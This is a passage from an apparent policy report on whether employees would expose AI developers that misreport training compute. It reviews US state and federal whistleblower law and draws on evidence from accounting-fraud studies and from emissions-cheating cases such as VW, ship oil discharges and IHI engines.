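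New York's law was signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a false compute figure matters in much the same way as under SB 53, for example when it lets a developer avoid publishing a transparency report. But New York could more easily start collecting the figure, because large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, containing whatever information the office requires. The law lists items such as names, addresses and owners. If the office also required the compute used for each model, reporting a false figure would itself be a breach.

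The office can impose a penalty of only $1,000 for each day that false information goes uncorrected. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to file. If a large developer fails to publish a required document or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

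Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) described an anti-retaliation clause in an earlier version of the bill. The final law has no such clause, but New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, partly makes up for this. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any federal, state or local law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Courts used to require a public danger, but the law firm Fisher Phillips explains that the amended section also covers reports of economic and financial wrongdoing. An engineer can therefore report a missing document without arguing that the model is dangerous.

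Section 740 also counts individual independent contractors as employees, so a freelance engineer is much better protected in New York than in California. A cluster operator at a cloud company may be less protected, because the section covers an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and a customer's secret training run does not clearly count as one. The section also does not cover reports to foreign regulators or breaches of foreign law, so it does not protect someone who reports a false EU filing.

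New York employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. With misreported compute, this could give a dishonest manager time to rename jobs or delete logs. Employees can skip this step if they reasonably believe that the supervisor would destroy evidence, or already knows and will not act. An engineer who has a message from the supervisor asking for a lower utilisation figure should have little difficulty showing a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knew and would not act.

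Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced whistleblower protection among the law's distinctive features, but the protection is mainly an advance on New York's act. The whistleblower section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows SB 53 and protects only covered employees. Other employees can still report violations under the state's older Whistleblower Act.

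Illinois also copied SB 53's gap in protection for covered employees who report a run that turns out to have stayed below the threshold. The gap is slightly wider in Illinois because the state's definition of a frontier developer does not mention intention, while California's includes companies that intended to pass 10^26 FLOP.

From 2028, large frontier developers in Illinois must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include compute records if it is unclear whether a model needed a transparency report. But a company that hides the only training run that would bring it under the law will not hire an auditor. The act also does not list auditors among the people employees can safely report to.

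### Immunity for disclosing trade secrets

An employer could threaten to sue an engineer who reveals trade secrets in a report about compute. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives some protection. Nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit, and it applies to contractors as well as employees.

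An engineer could therefore tell the New York Attorney General that a run used 30,000 H100s for 100 days at 41% utilisation without becoming liable under trade secret law. The immunity would not cover sending the same numbers to the EU's AI Office or a journalist. It also would not cover copying the company's training software for use in a new job, since that has nothing to do with reporting a violation. The immunity does not excuse breaking into a system to obtain the records.

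An employee may also have to go through part of a lawsuit before the immunity helps. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because it could not yet tell what the documents contained or how he would use them. This is another reason to describe the records to an official instead of copying them.

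The immunity does not stop an employer from firing someone. This leaves a gap in protection in California because section 1102.5 has a trade secret exception. An engineer could argue that the exception does not cover disclosures permitted by federal law, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

### Bills before Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) notes that the House version came from Representative Jay Obernolte, who had led an effort to override state AI laws, so protecting AI whistleblowers has support among people who otherwise want less regulation. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections.

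Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill the strongest of these proposals. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Federal law already uses this standard for government employees, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe, so it is easier to meet than SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

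The gain for detecting misreported compute would be modest. Suppose an engineer discovers that a company has hidden a training run of 3 x 10^26 FLOP. The size of the run is not a specific danger, but the report would probably count as describing one if the engineer also knows that the model helped testers design a biological weapon and that the company plans to release it without safeguards. A cluster operator who knows only which chips were used and when would have to identify a breach of federal law instead.

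Three other bills could help employees who report false compute figures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. It is unclear whether any of the three would protect whistleblowers directly. But if the regulator required developers to state their training compute, a false answer would break federal law, and California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 already protect employees who report such violations.

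Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly give a federal agency materially false information, even if the company was not required to provide any. An engineer who learns that a developer volunteered a false compute figure to an agency can therefore already report a federal offence. Developers may soon have more occasions to make such statements because, according to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A lie to a private auditor is not necessarily a lie to the government, though, so whether the law applies could depend on whether the figure was passed on to an agency.

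Progress in Congress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The defence bill is a more promising route because Congress passes one every year. Lawmakers were still discussing its contents on 3 December, when The Washington Sun reported that they were considering adding chip export controls.

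### Awards for reporting illegal chip exports

The US Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay people who report breaches of US export controls, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips. The Senate passed it unanimously and sent it to the House, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*. The act would cover anyone with original information, including people who are not US citizens. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, though the Commerce Department could require a name before paying an award.

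The bill could expose a concealed training run if the developer had obtained its chips illegally. Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a training run on that many chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 90 days.

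A shipping clerk who saw false export papers for 3,300 chips could report the shipment without knowing anything about AI. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether the report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. Investigators who traced the chips to a data centre might then discover the training run. If the department collected a $50 million fine, the clerk would receive between $5 million and $15 million. Two people who reported jointly would split the award equally.

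An employer that fired the clerk would owe double back pay and legal costs, and would have to offer the clerk the job back. As under Dodd-Frank, compliance and audit staff generally could not claim an award for what they learned in that role. They could if they had reported internally at least 120 days earlier, or reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation.

The bill would not help if the developer had bought the same chips legally and trained the model in Texas, even if the run were just as large and secret, because no chip would have crossed a border illegally. Nor would it cover a false utilisation figure or synthetic data work relabelled as a failed experiment. An engineer who knew about any of these would get neither an award nor protection from the bill.

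## How often insiders expose accounting fraud

Laws that depend on compute figures are too new to show how often insiders expose false figures. Accounting fraud is a similar offence with a much longer history. In both cases, a company gives outsiders a false number, and some employees can see the internal records that contradict it.

### Who exposed fraud at large American companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits. Lawyers file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so few large frauds become public without one. The researchers then excluded smaller and foreign companies, suits that courts dismissed, and suits that settled for less than $3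 million. The frauds are called "alleged" because the companies settled before any verdict.

For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud. They sometimes credited someone other than the person the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins. A law student and at least one of the researchers classified each case separately, and the researchers classified them all again a year later. Share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they identified, which suggests they had usually found the right event.

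The companies' own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, mostly after a change of management or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
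| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than the auditors or the SEC, although they had no duty to look for any. Dyck, Morse and Zingales think this is because employees come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. In their statistical model, people without inside access were 15 percentage points less likely to expose a fraud. The figure of 19% for employees that also circulates comes from their 2007 draft.

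The true share for employees may be higher than 17%, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or analyst who then got the credit. But the 17% covers only cases that outsiders or employees exposed. Including the 64 cases that companies revealed themselves lowers the employees' share to 12%.

Many of the employees who gave their names worked in finance. They included a corporate controller, an assistant treasurer, a senior finance executive and two chief financial officers, one of a division. People in these jobs can compare internal records with the published accounts. At an AI developer, the closest equivalent is a compliance officer with access to the training logs, and few developers are likely to have many of them. The named employees also included an engineer at Northeast Utilities, a power company, where the misconduct came up during work on safety standards.

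### Awards

The study's best evidence on whether awards encourage employees to expose fraud comes from healthcare. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Employees exposed seven of the 17 healthcare frauds, or 41%, but only 19 of the 135 in other industries, or 14%. Two of the awards were for $35 million each, and another was for $70 million.

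Dyck and colleagues considered two other explanations for the difference. Employees in regulated industries might feel a stronger moral duty to report, but the researchers found no sign that they reported more often. Healthcare companies might also have fewer layers of management, so that more employees see what executives do. Employees did report less often in industries with more layers, but allowing for this left the healthcare effect about the same size. The main weakness of the healthcare result is that it rests on few cases. If someone else had exposed two of the seven frauds that healthcare employees exposed, the employees' share would have been 29%.

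Awards could also attract false accusations. The researchers tested this by counting weak shareholder suits, meaning those that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums. A smaller share of suits were weak against healthcare companies (13 of 30) than against other companies (272 of 471). This evidence is indirect, because an employee can make a baseless claim to the government without a shareholder suing. A regulator that pays for tips about compute should still expect to spend time on bad ones.

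### Retaliation and legal protection

The whistleblower stayed anonymous in 37% of the employee cases. Of those who gave their names, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Some also had to leave their industry or their town. Jim Alderson, who exposed fraud at the hospital company Quorum, lost his job and moved between five towns in the next ten years, though he eventually shared in the largest of the three awards.

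The 82% figure comes from only 17 cases and relies on the employees' own accounts. It also leaves out employees who stayed silent. As Dyck and colleagues point out, people who report have presumably decided that reporting is worth the consequences, so the average employee might expect to fare worse.

Congress tried to protect whistleblowers from retaliation with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The researchers found no evidence that its protections led more employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 18% of the frauds that ended before the act and 13% of those that ended after it.

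However, that comparison cannot show that the protections failed. The second figure is five cases out of 38, and two more would have brought it back to 18%. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, perhaps partly because the act gave them new duties. That rise would have reduced employees' share even if employees had reported as often as before. The data also cover only about two years after the act.

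The researchers suggest several reasons why legal protection might do little. A law can save a whistleblower's current job but not their friendships at work or chances of promotion, and it is useless if the fraud bankrupts the company. Bankruptcy is a smaller worry for someone reporting a false compute figure, since even the EU's maximum fine would leave most developers in business. The other two reasons also apply to an engineer at an AI company. California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 rely on the same kind of protection as Sarbanes-Oxley and offer no award, so the accounting evidence gives little reason to expect them to produce many reports on their own.

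### Frauds that nobody exposed

These percentages cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't measure how many frauds employees and outsiders missed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

About one in five large listed American companies had Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After Enron's fraud became public, these companies had to find new auditors, who had good reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, short sellers and the companies' own directors also looked harder. The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that started before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The companies could not have behaved better in advance, because nobody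 expected the extra scrutiny.

The calculation is a simple ratio:

Share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

Suppose fraud comes to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, then 6% of the other companies also committed fraud, and only a third of those that did were caught.

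To test whether fraud had been equally common in the two groups, the researchers compared them on eight measures for 1998–2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients had been worse. They repeated the comparison for 2004–2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference. The estimate also assumes that the new auditors caught every fraud, which is almost certainly false, since even a suspicious auditor will miss some. The true detection rate is therefore probably lower than the estimate.

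The estimated share of fraud that is detected depends on what counts as fraud. It was 29% for frauds that auditors exposed, 34% for corrections of misstated accounts, 47% for securities fraud in general and 52% for cases that led to SEC accounting enforcement. The researchers trusted the first two estimates most, because new auditors were especially likely to find such problems. Together these give a best estimate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. On this basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

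If a third of frauds come to light and employees expose 12% of those, as the two studies suggest, then employees are the first to expose roughly one fraud in 25. The studies define fraud slightly differently, and including secret tips would raise the number. But even if employees exposed three times as many cases as were found in the first study, that would be only about one fraud in eight. At that rate, a regulator that received no tips would learn very little about whether companies were complying.

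### Why fraud examiners report a higher figure

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, reports a larger role for employees. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips led to the detection of 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they were the source in roughly 24% of all cases, twice their share in the study of large American companies.

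Unlike misreporting compute, most of these cases were offences against the employer. ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. About 90% of the cases included theft or misuse of the employer's assets, such as false invoices or inflated expenses, while only 6% included false financial statements. An employee who reports a colleague for stealing is helping the company, and the manager who receives the tip will usually want to act on it. But a developer that understates its training compute does so for its own benefit, and an employee who reports it exposes the company to a fine and may also expose the manager who ordered the false figure.

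Much of the rest of the tips came from customers (21%) and vendors (11%). They often notice theft because they receive a strange invoice or a request for a bribe. An AI company's customers would notice nothing odd about a model if the company had reported only half the compute used to train it. Its cloud provider might notice the underreporting, but only for chips the company rented.

The few cases of false financial statements are a better comparison. They lasted a median of 24 months before detection, compared with 12 months for all cases. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, while those by ordinary employees lasted 8. If a false compute figure went undetected for as long as a typical false financial statement, the developer would have released the model, and perhaps replaced it, before the regulator found out.

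Frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all lasted a median of 12 months. This is some evidence against the idea that a secret soon gets out once several people share it. However, the figures count people who took part in the fraud, and a concealed training run would also have many witnesses who gained nothing from hiding it.

The examiners' data give some support for setting up proper reporting channels. Organisations with a hotline or similar mechanism detected fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one, and their median loss was $100,000 rather than $150,000. Well-run organisations are probably more likely both to have hotlines and to catch fraud in other ways, so hotlines may not explain all of the difference.

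### The SEC's award programme

By 2024 the SEC's award programme had granted whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion, according to the agency's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two people had sent more than 14,000 of the previous year's 24,980 tips, a total given by the law firm Phillips & Cohen. Excluding their tips, the number rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

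Only 11% of the 2025 tips were about companies' disclosures and finances, the category closest to misreporting compute. Many more were about market manipulation and fraudulent investment offers, which outsiders can often spot.

Whistleblower awards vary greatly from year to year. The SEC awarded more than $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024 and just over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reported that awards more than doubled in fiscal 2026. They may not stay high, because the SEC can pay only a share of the penalties it collects. According to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money obtained through them to about $1.1 billion.

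Some cases show how insiders can help after an investigation has begun. One whistleblower explained complicated transactions, identified important witnesses and documents, and helped SEC staff draft subpoenas. An engineer could do much the same for the AI Office. But the SEC whistleblower had received no money by the end of the year, because the agency had not yet collected any from the company.

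The SEC also reduced eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblower had waited too long to report, and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. A compute regulator would similarly need to pay participants reduced awards rather than exclude them, because the engineer who supplied the false utilisation figure may have the best evidence and would otherwise have no financial reason to come forward.

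These figures show that a permanent award programme can attract thousands of tips a year, and that some of them lead to penalties. They do not show what share of frauds the programme exposes, since nobody knows how many frauds there were. They also do not show how many companies stayed honest because they feared a tip, and there could be more of these companies than successful cases.

### What applies to compute figures

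Employees should have at least as great an advantage in detecting misreported compute as they had in accounting cases. An infrastructure engineer sees utilisation in the course of daily work, while a regulator has to know which records to ask for. The evidence on awards probably applies too, but the amounts would depend on the size of the penalties. A 10% to 30% share of the EU's €15 million fine would be €1.5 million to €4.5 million. The same share of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, which might not make up for losing a well-paid job. Under the SEC's rules, a single $1 million penalty would be just too small to earn an award.

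The greatest difference between accounting fraud and misreported compute is that developers have no audited compute accounts. A listed company follows detailed accounting standards, and an independent auditor checks its financial statements every year. An accountant who finds revenue from a nonexistent customer can point to a specific false entry, but an engineer who suspects a false compute figure may have to reconstruct the total from several teams' records and then decide which experiments and synthetic data to include. The developer can dispute every step, and there is no earlier audited figure to settle the dispute.

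Many of the non-employees who expose accounting fraud depend on published accounts. Auditors, analysts, short sellers, shareholders, law firms and the SEC together exposed 79 of the 152 cases in the study by Dyck and colleagues. If those 79 frauds had gone undetected, employees would have exposed 26 of the remaining 73, or 36%. Their share would have doubled even though they exposed the same number of frauds. A regulator could therefore learn of most of its compute cases from insiders and still miss nearly all the violations.

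Accounting fraud also tends to become harder to hide with time, because a company that reports profits it does not have may eventually run out of cash. This helps explain why so many companies revealed their own frauds during a financial crisis. A false compute figure creates no such pressure, because the model works equally well whatever number the developer reported, and the logs that could show the true figure may disappear.

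Industry regulators exposed 20 of the accounting fraud cases, sometimes while using their powers for an unrelated purpose. The AI Office could similarly discover a false compute figure while investigating a serious incident, even if no employee had reported it.

A regulator could also copy the method of the Andersen study by closely examining the training records of a randomly chosen group of developers and comparing the violations it found with those that came to light among other developers. The estimate would be rough because there are far fewer large AI developers than listed companies, but it would give the regulator some idea of how many false figures insiders were failing to report.

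## How often insiders expose emissions cheating

Statistics on whistleblowing are better for accounting fraud, but emissions cheating is more similar to misreporting compute. In both cases, the false number describes a physical process that engineers measure in their daily work, and the regulator relies on the company's account of it. No study appears to have estimated what share of emissions cheating insiders expose. The evidence is a few well-documented cases and some figures on prosecutions for pollution from ships.

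### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen (VW) sold about 585,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected when a regulator was testing them. The software ran the exhaust controls fully during laboratory tests but weakened them on the road, where the vehicles emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that cause smog and respiratory disease. US law calls such software a defeat device. When VW pleaded guilty in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts with the US Department of Justice that describes what employees knew and whom they told.

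Engineers objected to the software from the beginning. In May 2006 one warned colleagues by email that the software, which came from VW's subsidiary Audi, was pure test-cheating and unusable in its existing form. That autumn, junior engineers took their objections to the head of engine development for the VW brand. In November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The team argued about the software again in October 2007. Goodman's *Why Volkswagen Cheated* reports that workers also told supervisors about the cheating in 2011, and the supervisors ignored them. In July 2012 engineers told two senior supervisors that the software was probably causing exhaust parts to fail, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it. Some employees raised concerns again before a supervisor approved an improved version in April 2013.

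All these warnings went to people inside the company, and there is no public sign that anyone told a regulator before August 2015, although many people knew. *How VW Paid $25 Billion for ‘Dieselgate’ — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018) reported that American and German prosecutors had identified more than 40 people involved, at three VW brands and the supplier Bosch. Courts are still deciding who knew what. A fifth major fraud trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the software and failing to stop production and sales.

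Outsiders detected the cheating first. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure exhaust from diesel vehicles on the road. Two of the three vehicles the university tested were VW models with the software, and they emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit for laboratory tests. VW employees learned of the results in March 2014.

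The road tests revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. For more than a year, VW gave the California Air Resources Board (CARB) false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and American regulators threatened not to approve VW's 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, supervisors approved a script for keeping the software secret in a meeting with CARB. The next day, an employee disobeyed and told CARB that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the test rig than on the road. VW formally admitted using a defeat device on 3 September.

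The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen's Diesel Whistleblower Identified in New Book* (2017) names the employee as Stuart Johnson. A senior CARB official confirms in the book, by the journalist Jack Ewing, that Johnson was the first to tell the agency about the software. Johnson cooperated with prosecutors, who agreed not to prosecute him in the United States. His colleague Oliver Schmidt, who had followed the company's script and lied to two CARB officials earlier that August, received seven years in prison.

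Johnson's disclosure therefore came 17 months after VW employees learned of the road tests and more than nine years after the first internal objection. It was still valuable because it gave regulators evidence that deliberate cheating explained the measurements. But by then the regulators had their own data and were blocking sales, so VW probably could not have kept the secret much longer. The case is poor evidence that anyone would have approached a regulator who suspected nothing. The disclosure covered only VW's 2.0-litre engines. In November 2015 the federal Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating with its 3.0-litre engines too, which VW denied but Audi conceded two weeks later.

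Many more employees talked once VW promised not to punish them. IndustryWeek reported that around 50 came forward before an amnesty expired at the end of November 2015, although the offer excluded managers. Siemens had made a similar offer during a bribery investigation in 2008, and dozens of its employees responded, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2015). Around the time of VW's admission, about 40 other people at VW and Audi deleted thousands of documents to protect the company and themselves, after a company lawyer made remarks that several of them took as a suggestion to do so. VW later recovered many of the files. Employees at an AI developer could delete job logs as quickly, and the logs might be harder to recover if the company routinely deletes old ones.

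### Oil discharges from ships

Insiders play a much larger part in prosecutions for illegal oil discharges. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under international rules, the crew must clean it with an oily water separator before pumping it overboard, and log the operation in an oil record book. To save time or money, a chief engineer may have the crew fit a pipe that bypasses the separator, then falsely record in the book that the separator was used.

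Anyone who works in the engine room can see the pipe, photograph it and compare the record book with what the crew did. Emery (2012) described in the New York Times how a crewman named Salvador Lopez passed a note to an inspector during his ship's first visit to the United States. Lopez had hundreds of photographs of illegal dumping on his phone, and two companies pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $1.2 million each. The Center for Public Integrity reported that, in a case against Overseas Shipholding Group, one crewman had kept a journal hidden inside another book. The company was sending an engineer back to the Philippines after he alleged wrongdoing, and he reached the Coast Guard with the help of a hotel night clerk.

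In these cases the false record is usually the crime. Foreign ships often discharge oil in international waters, where the United States generally cannot prosecute the pollution itself. It can, however, prosecute a ship that enters an American port with a false record book. The law firm Winston & Strawn describes the lying as the basis for these prosecutions. A compute case would be similar, because training a large model is legal and the offence is misreporting it.

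The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court award up to half of the criminal fine to people whose information leads to a conviction. Marine Link's *Ship Owner Fined, Whistleblower Rewarded* (2007) describes a crew member who received the full half, $250,000, after a shipowner failed to keep an accurate record book. Lopez stood to collect as much as $925,000. Overseas Shipholding paid a $37 million fine, of which 12 crew members received $437,500 each, or 14% in total. The press probably reports large awards more often than small ones, so a typical award may be smaller.

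The Justice Department estimated that over 50% of prosecutions involving oily water separators began with crew reports, according to Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012). Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) puts the share at 76% for 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017. Those cases led to more than $270 million in sanctions and awards to 206 people. The higher estimate comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that specialises in whistleblowing and so has an interest in the result. Even the lower estimate is about three times the share for accounting fraud, where employees exposed 17% of the cases revealed by employees or outsiders.

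Neither figure measures the share of illegal discharges that crews report, because nobody knows how many discharges there are. Outsiders rarely see a ship pump waste into the open sea at night, so most cases would come from crews even if very few crew members reported what they saw.

The awards probably explain part of the difference from VW, but crew members also have an unusually good opportunity to report cheating, because inspectors come aboard in port and a crew member can show them the pipe the same day. In a court brief that the Environmental Law Institute reproduces in part, the Justice Department defended the awards, arguing that they reward crew members for taking a risk and may encourage others to alert inspectors.

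Critics object that awards can delay reports. Maritime Professional described cases in which crew members gathered evidence for months, and suggested that some were waiting for an American port instead of telling the company's safety contact on shore, who could have stopped the dumping. An engineer hoping for a share of a fine might similarly let a training run finish before reporting it. A compute regulator could discourage this by reducing awards for late reports, as the SEC does. Winston & Strawn reported that defence lawyers also accused the Coast Guard of intimidating seafarers and complained that the authorities kept foreign crew members in the United States for many months. The Justice Department's speaker rejected the criticism.

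### Falsified engine tests in Japan

In a more recent case, an employee of IHI Power Systems, which makes ship engines, told the company in February 2024 that it was giving customers false fuel consumption figures. Senior management and the human resources department had just held talks with staff to improve the company's culture. Interviews confirmed the report within two weeks, and the parent company, IHI Corporation, informed the government and the public on 24 April. Its *Notice of Misconduct by a consolidated Subsidiary of the Company* (2024) contains the results of its investigation.

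Staff wrote the measured values on internal forms. If an engine had missed its specification, they often changed the numbers when they entered them into a computer. They also changed figures for engines that had passed, for instance to match an engine the customer had bought earlier. They falsified records for 4,918 of the 6,567 engines shipped since 2003, although only 1,952 had missed the specification. When customers watched a test closely, staff sometimes made the flow meter itself show a false reading, by diverting fuel around it or altering its settings. The investigators found 52 such cases.

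Fuel consumption is one of the inputs for calculating NOx emissions, much as utilisation is one of the inputs for calculating compute. At the company's Niigata plant, staff had altered inputs in 213 of 296 official NOx tests. Most of the original forms survived, so investigators could redo the calculations, and they found that ten tests had exceeded the legal limit by about 1% to 2%. The other engine plant had falsified fuel figures for customers but not its NOx tests. Its engines could meet both the NOx limit and the fuel specification, so staff had no reason to cheat on those tests. Similarly, only some AI developers have a model close enough to a compute threshold for a small change to matter.

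The Maritime Executive's *Whistleblower Reveals Japanese Engine Manufacturer Faked Fuel Data* (2024) dates the falsification to the 1980s at one plant and to 2001 at the other. Many people who had worked on the engines knew about it, including some company officers. IHI had stepped up its compliance work in 2019, but many who knew stayed silent because they expected exposure to cause a major problem. Staff also told themselves that slightly inaccurate records were acceptable if the engines were safe. An AI engineer could easily take the same view of a compute figure reported 15% too low.

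The report led to discoveries at other companies. After the Japanese government reminded engine makers of their obligations, Hitachi Zosen reviewed its own tests and found altered fuel data, The Maritime Executive reported. Kawasaki Heavy Industries followed in August. Another 18 manufacturers told the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism that they had found nothing, which is weaker evidence than an inspection would be. A later review for the ministry concluded that the state had missed the misconduct because it happened where inspectors were not looking. It recommended that inspectors check every engine's NOx test in principle, instead of a sample.

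One employee exposed a practice that inspectors and customers had missed, without any known award. But many other people could have reported it during the previous four decades or so.

### Which case a false compute figure resembles

The table compares the three cases with a developer that understates the compute used in a declared training run.

| | VW | Ship discharges | IHI engines | Understated compute |
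|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who knew | More than 40 | Part of a small crew | Many, including officers | Possibly only a few who know both the true and the reported figure |
| Evidence | Cars, software, emails | Bypass pipe, photographs, record book | Original test forms | Job logs, utilisation records, drafts of the report |
| Award for reporting | None known | Up to half of the fine | None known | None under SB 53 or the AI Act |
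| Dependence on the job | High, with long careers at the region's dominant employer | High, since the company can also send crew home | Unclear | Varies, but other developers want the same skills |
| Independent measurement | Possible on any road | Difficult at sea | Possible, but staff controlled the meters | None at present |
| Insider's part | Confirmed what outsiders had found | Started most prosecutions | Started the investigation | No known case |

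The ship cases stand out for their awards and for evidence that an inspector can check on the spot. The number of people who knew does not explain the differences between cases, since VW and IHI kept their secrets for years even though dozens of people knew, while crews of perhaps a dozen have exposed many shipping companies. Nor does dependence on the job, because a foreign seafarer has at least as much to fear from an employer as a German engineer does.

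In several of these cases, insiders also spoke up when given an opportunity. Johnson was already in a meeting with CARB, Lopez had an inspector in front of him, and the IHI employee came forward after talks with management. The 50 VW employees responded to an offer of amnesty. Two companies and one crewman are too few to establish a rule, and some crew members contacted the Coast Guard on their own initiative. Still, a regulator that interviews engineers may well learn things it would not hear through a hotline.

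An understated compute figure most resembles the Japanese engine data. In both cases, staff record the true measurement for their own use, someone reports a different number in an official document, and the product works just as well. Nobody is visibly hurt, so employees can easily regard the false number as a paperwork problem. Detection is probably even less likely for compute, because most AI engineers never see the report, while IHI's test operators changed the records themselves. But engineers who had no part in the deception have less to fear from exposing it than the people who wrote VW's software.

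A hidden data centre has more in common with the ship cases. A contractor can photograph it, and an inspector can visit and find the chips. But the contractor could not expect an award under present AI laws. If the EU copied the American shipping rule, the contractor could receive half of a €15 million fine, or €7.5 million, which is far more than any of the ship awards described above.

The VW case shows how useful it is for a regulator to have measurements that the company does not control, and CARB has since developed further tests to find hidden software. West Virginia University could test the cars because VW sold them to the public, and the excess emissions were so large that even a rough measurement would have revealed them. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but its abilities only loosely indicate how much compute was used to train it. They might notice if the reported figure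 was wrong by a factor of 40. But if a developer used 1.2 x 10^25 FLOP and reported 0.9 x 10^25, the first person to detect the discrepancy would almost certainly have to be an employee.

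## Estimating the chance that an AI company employee reports

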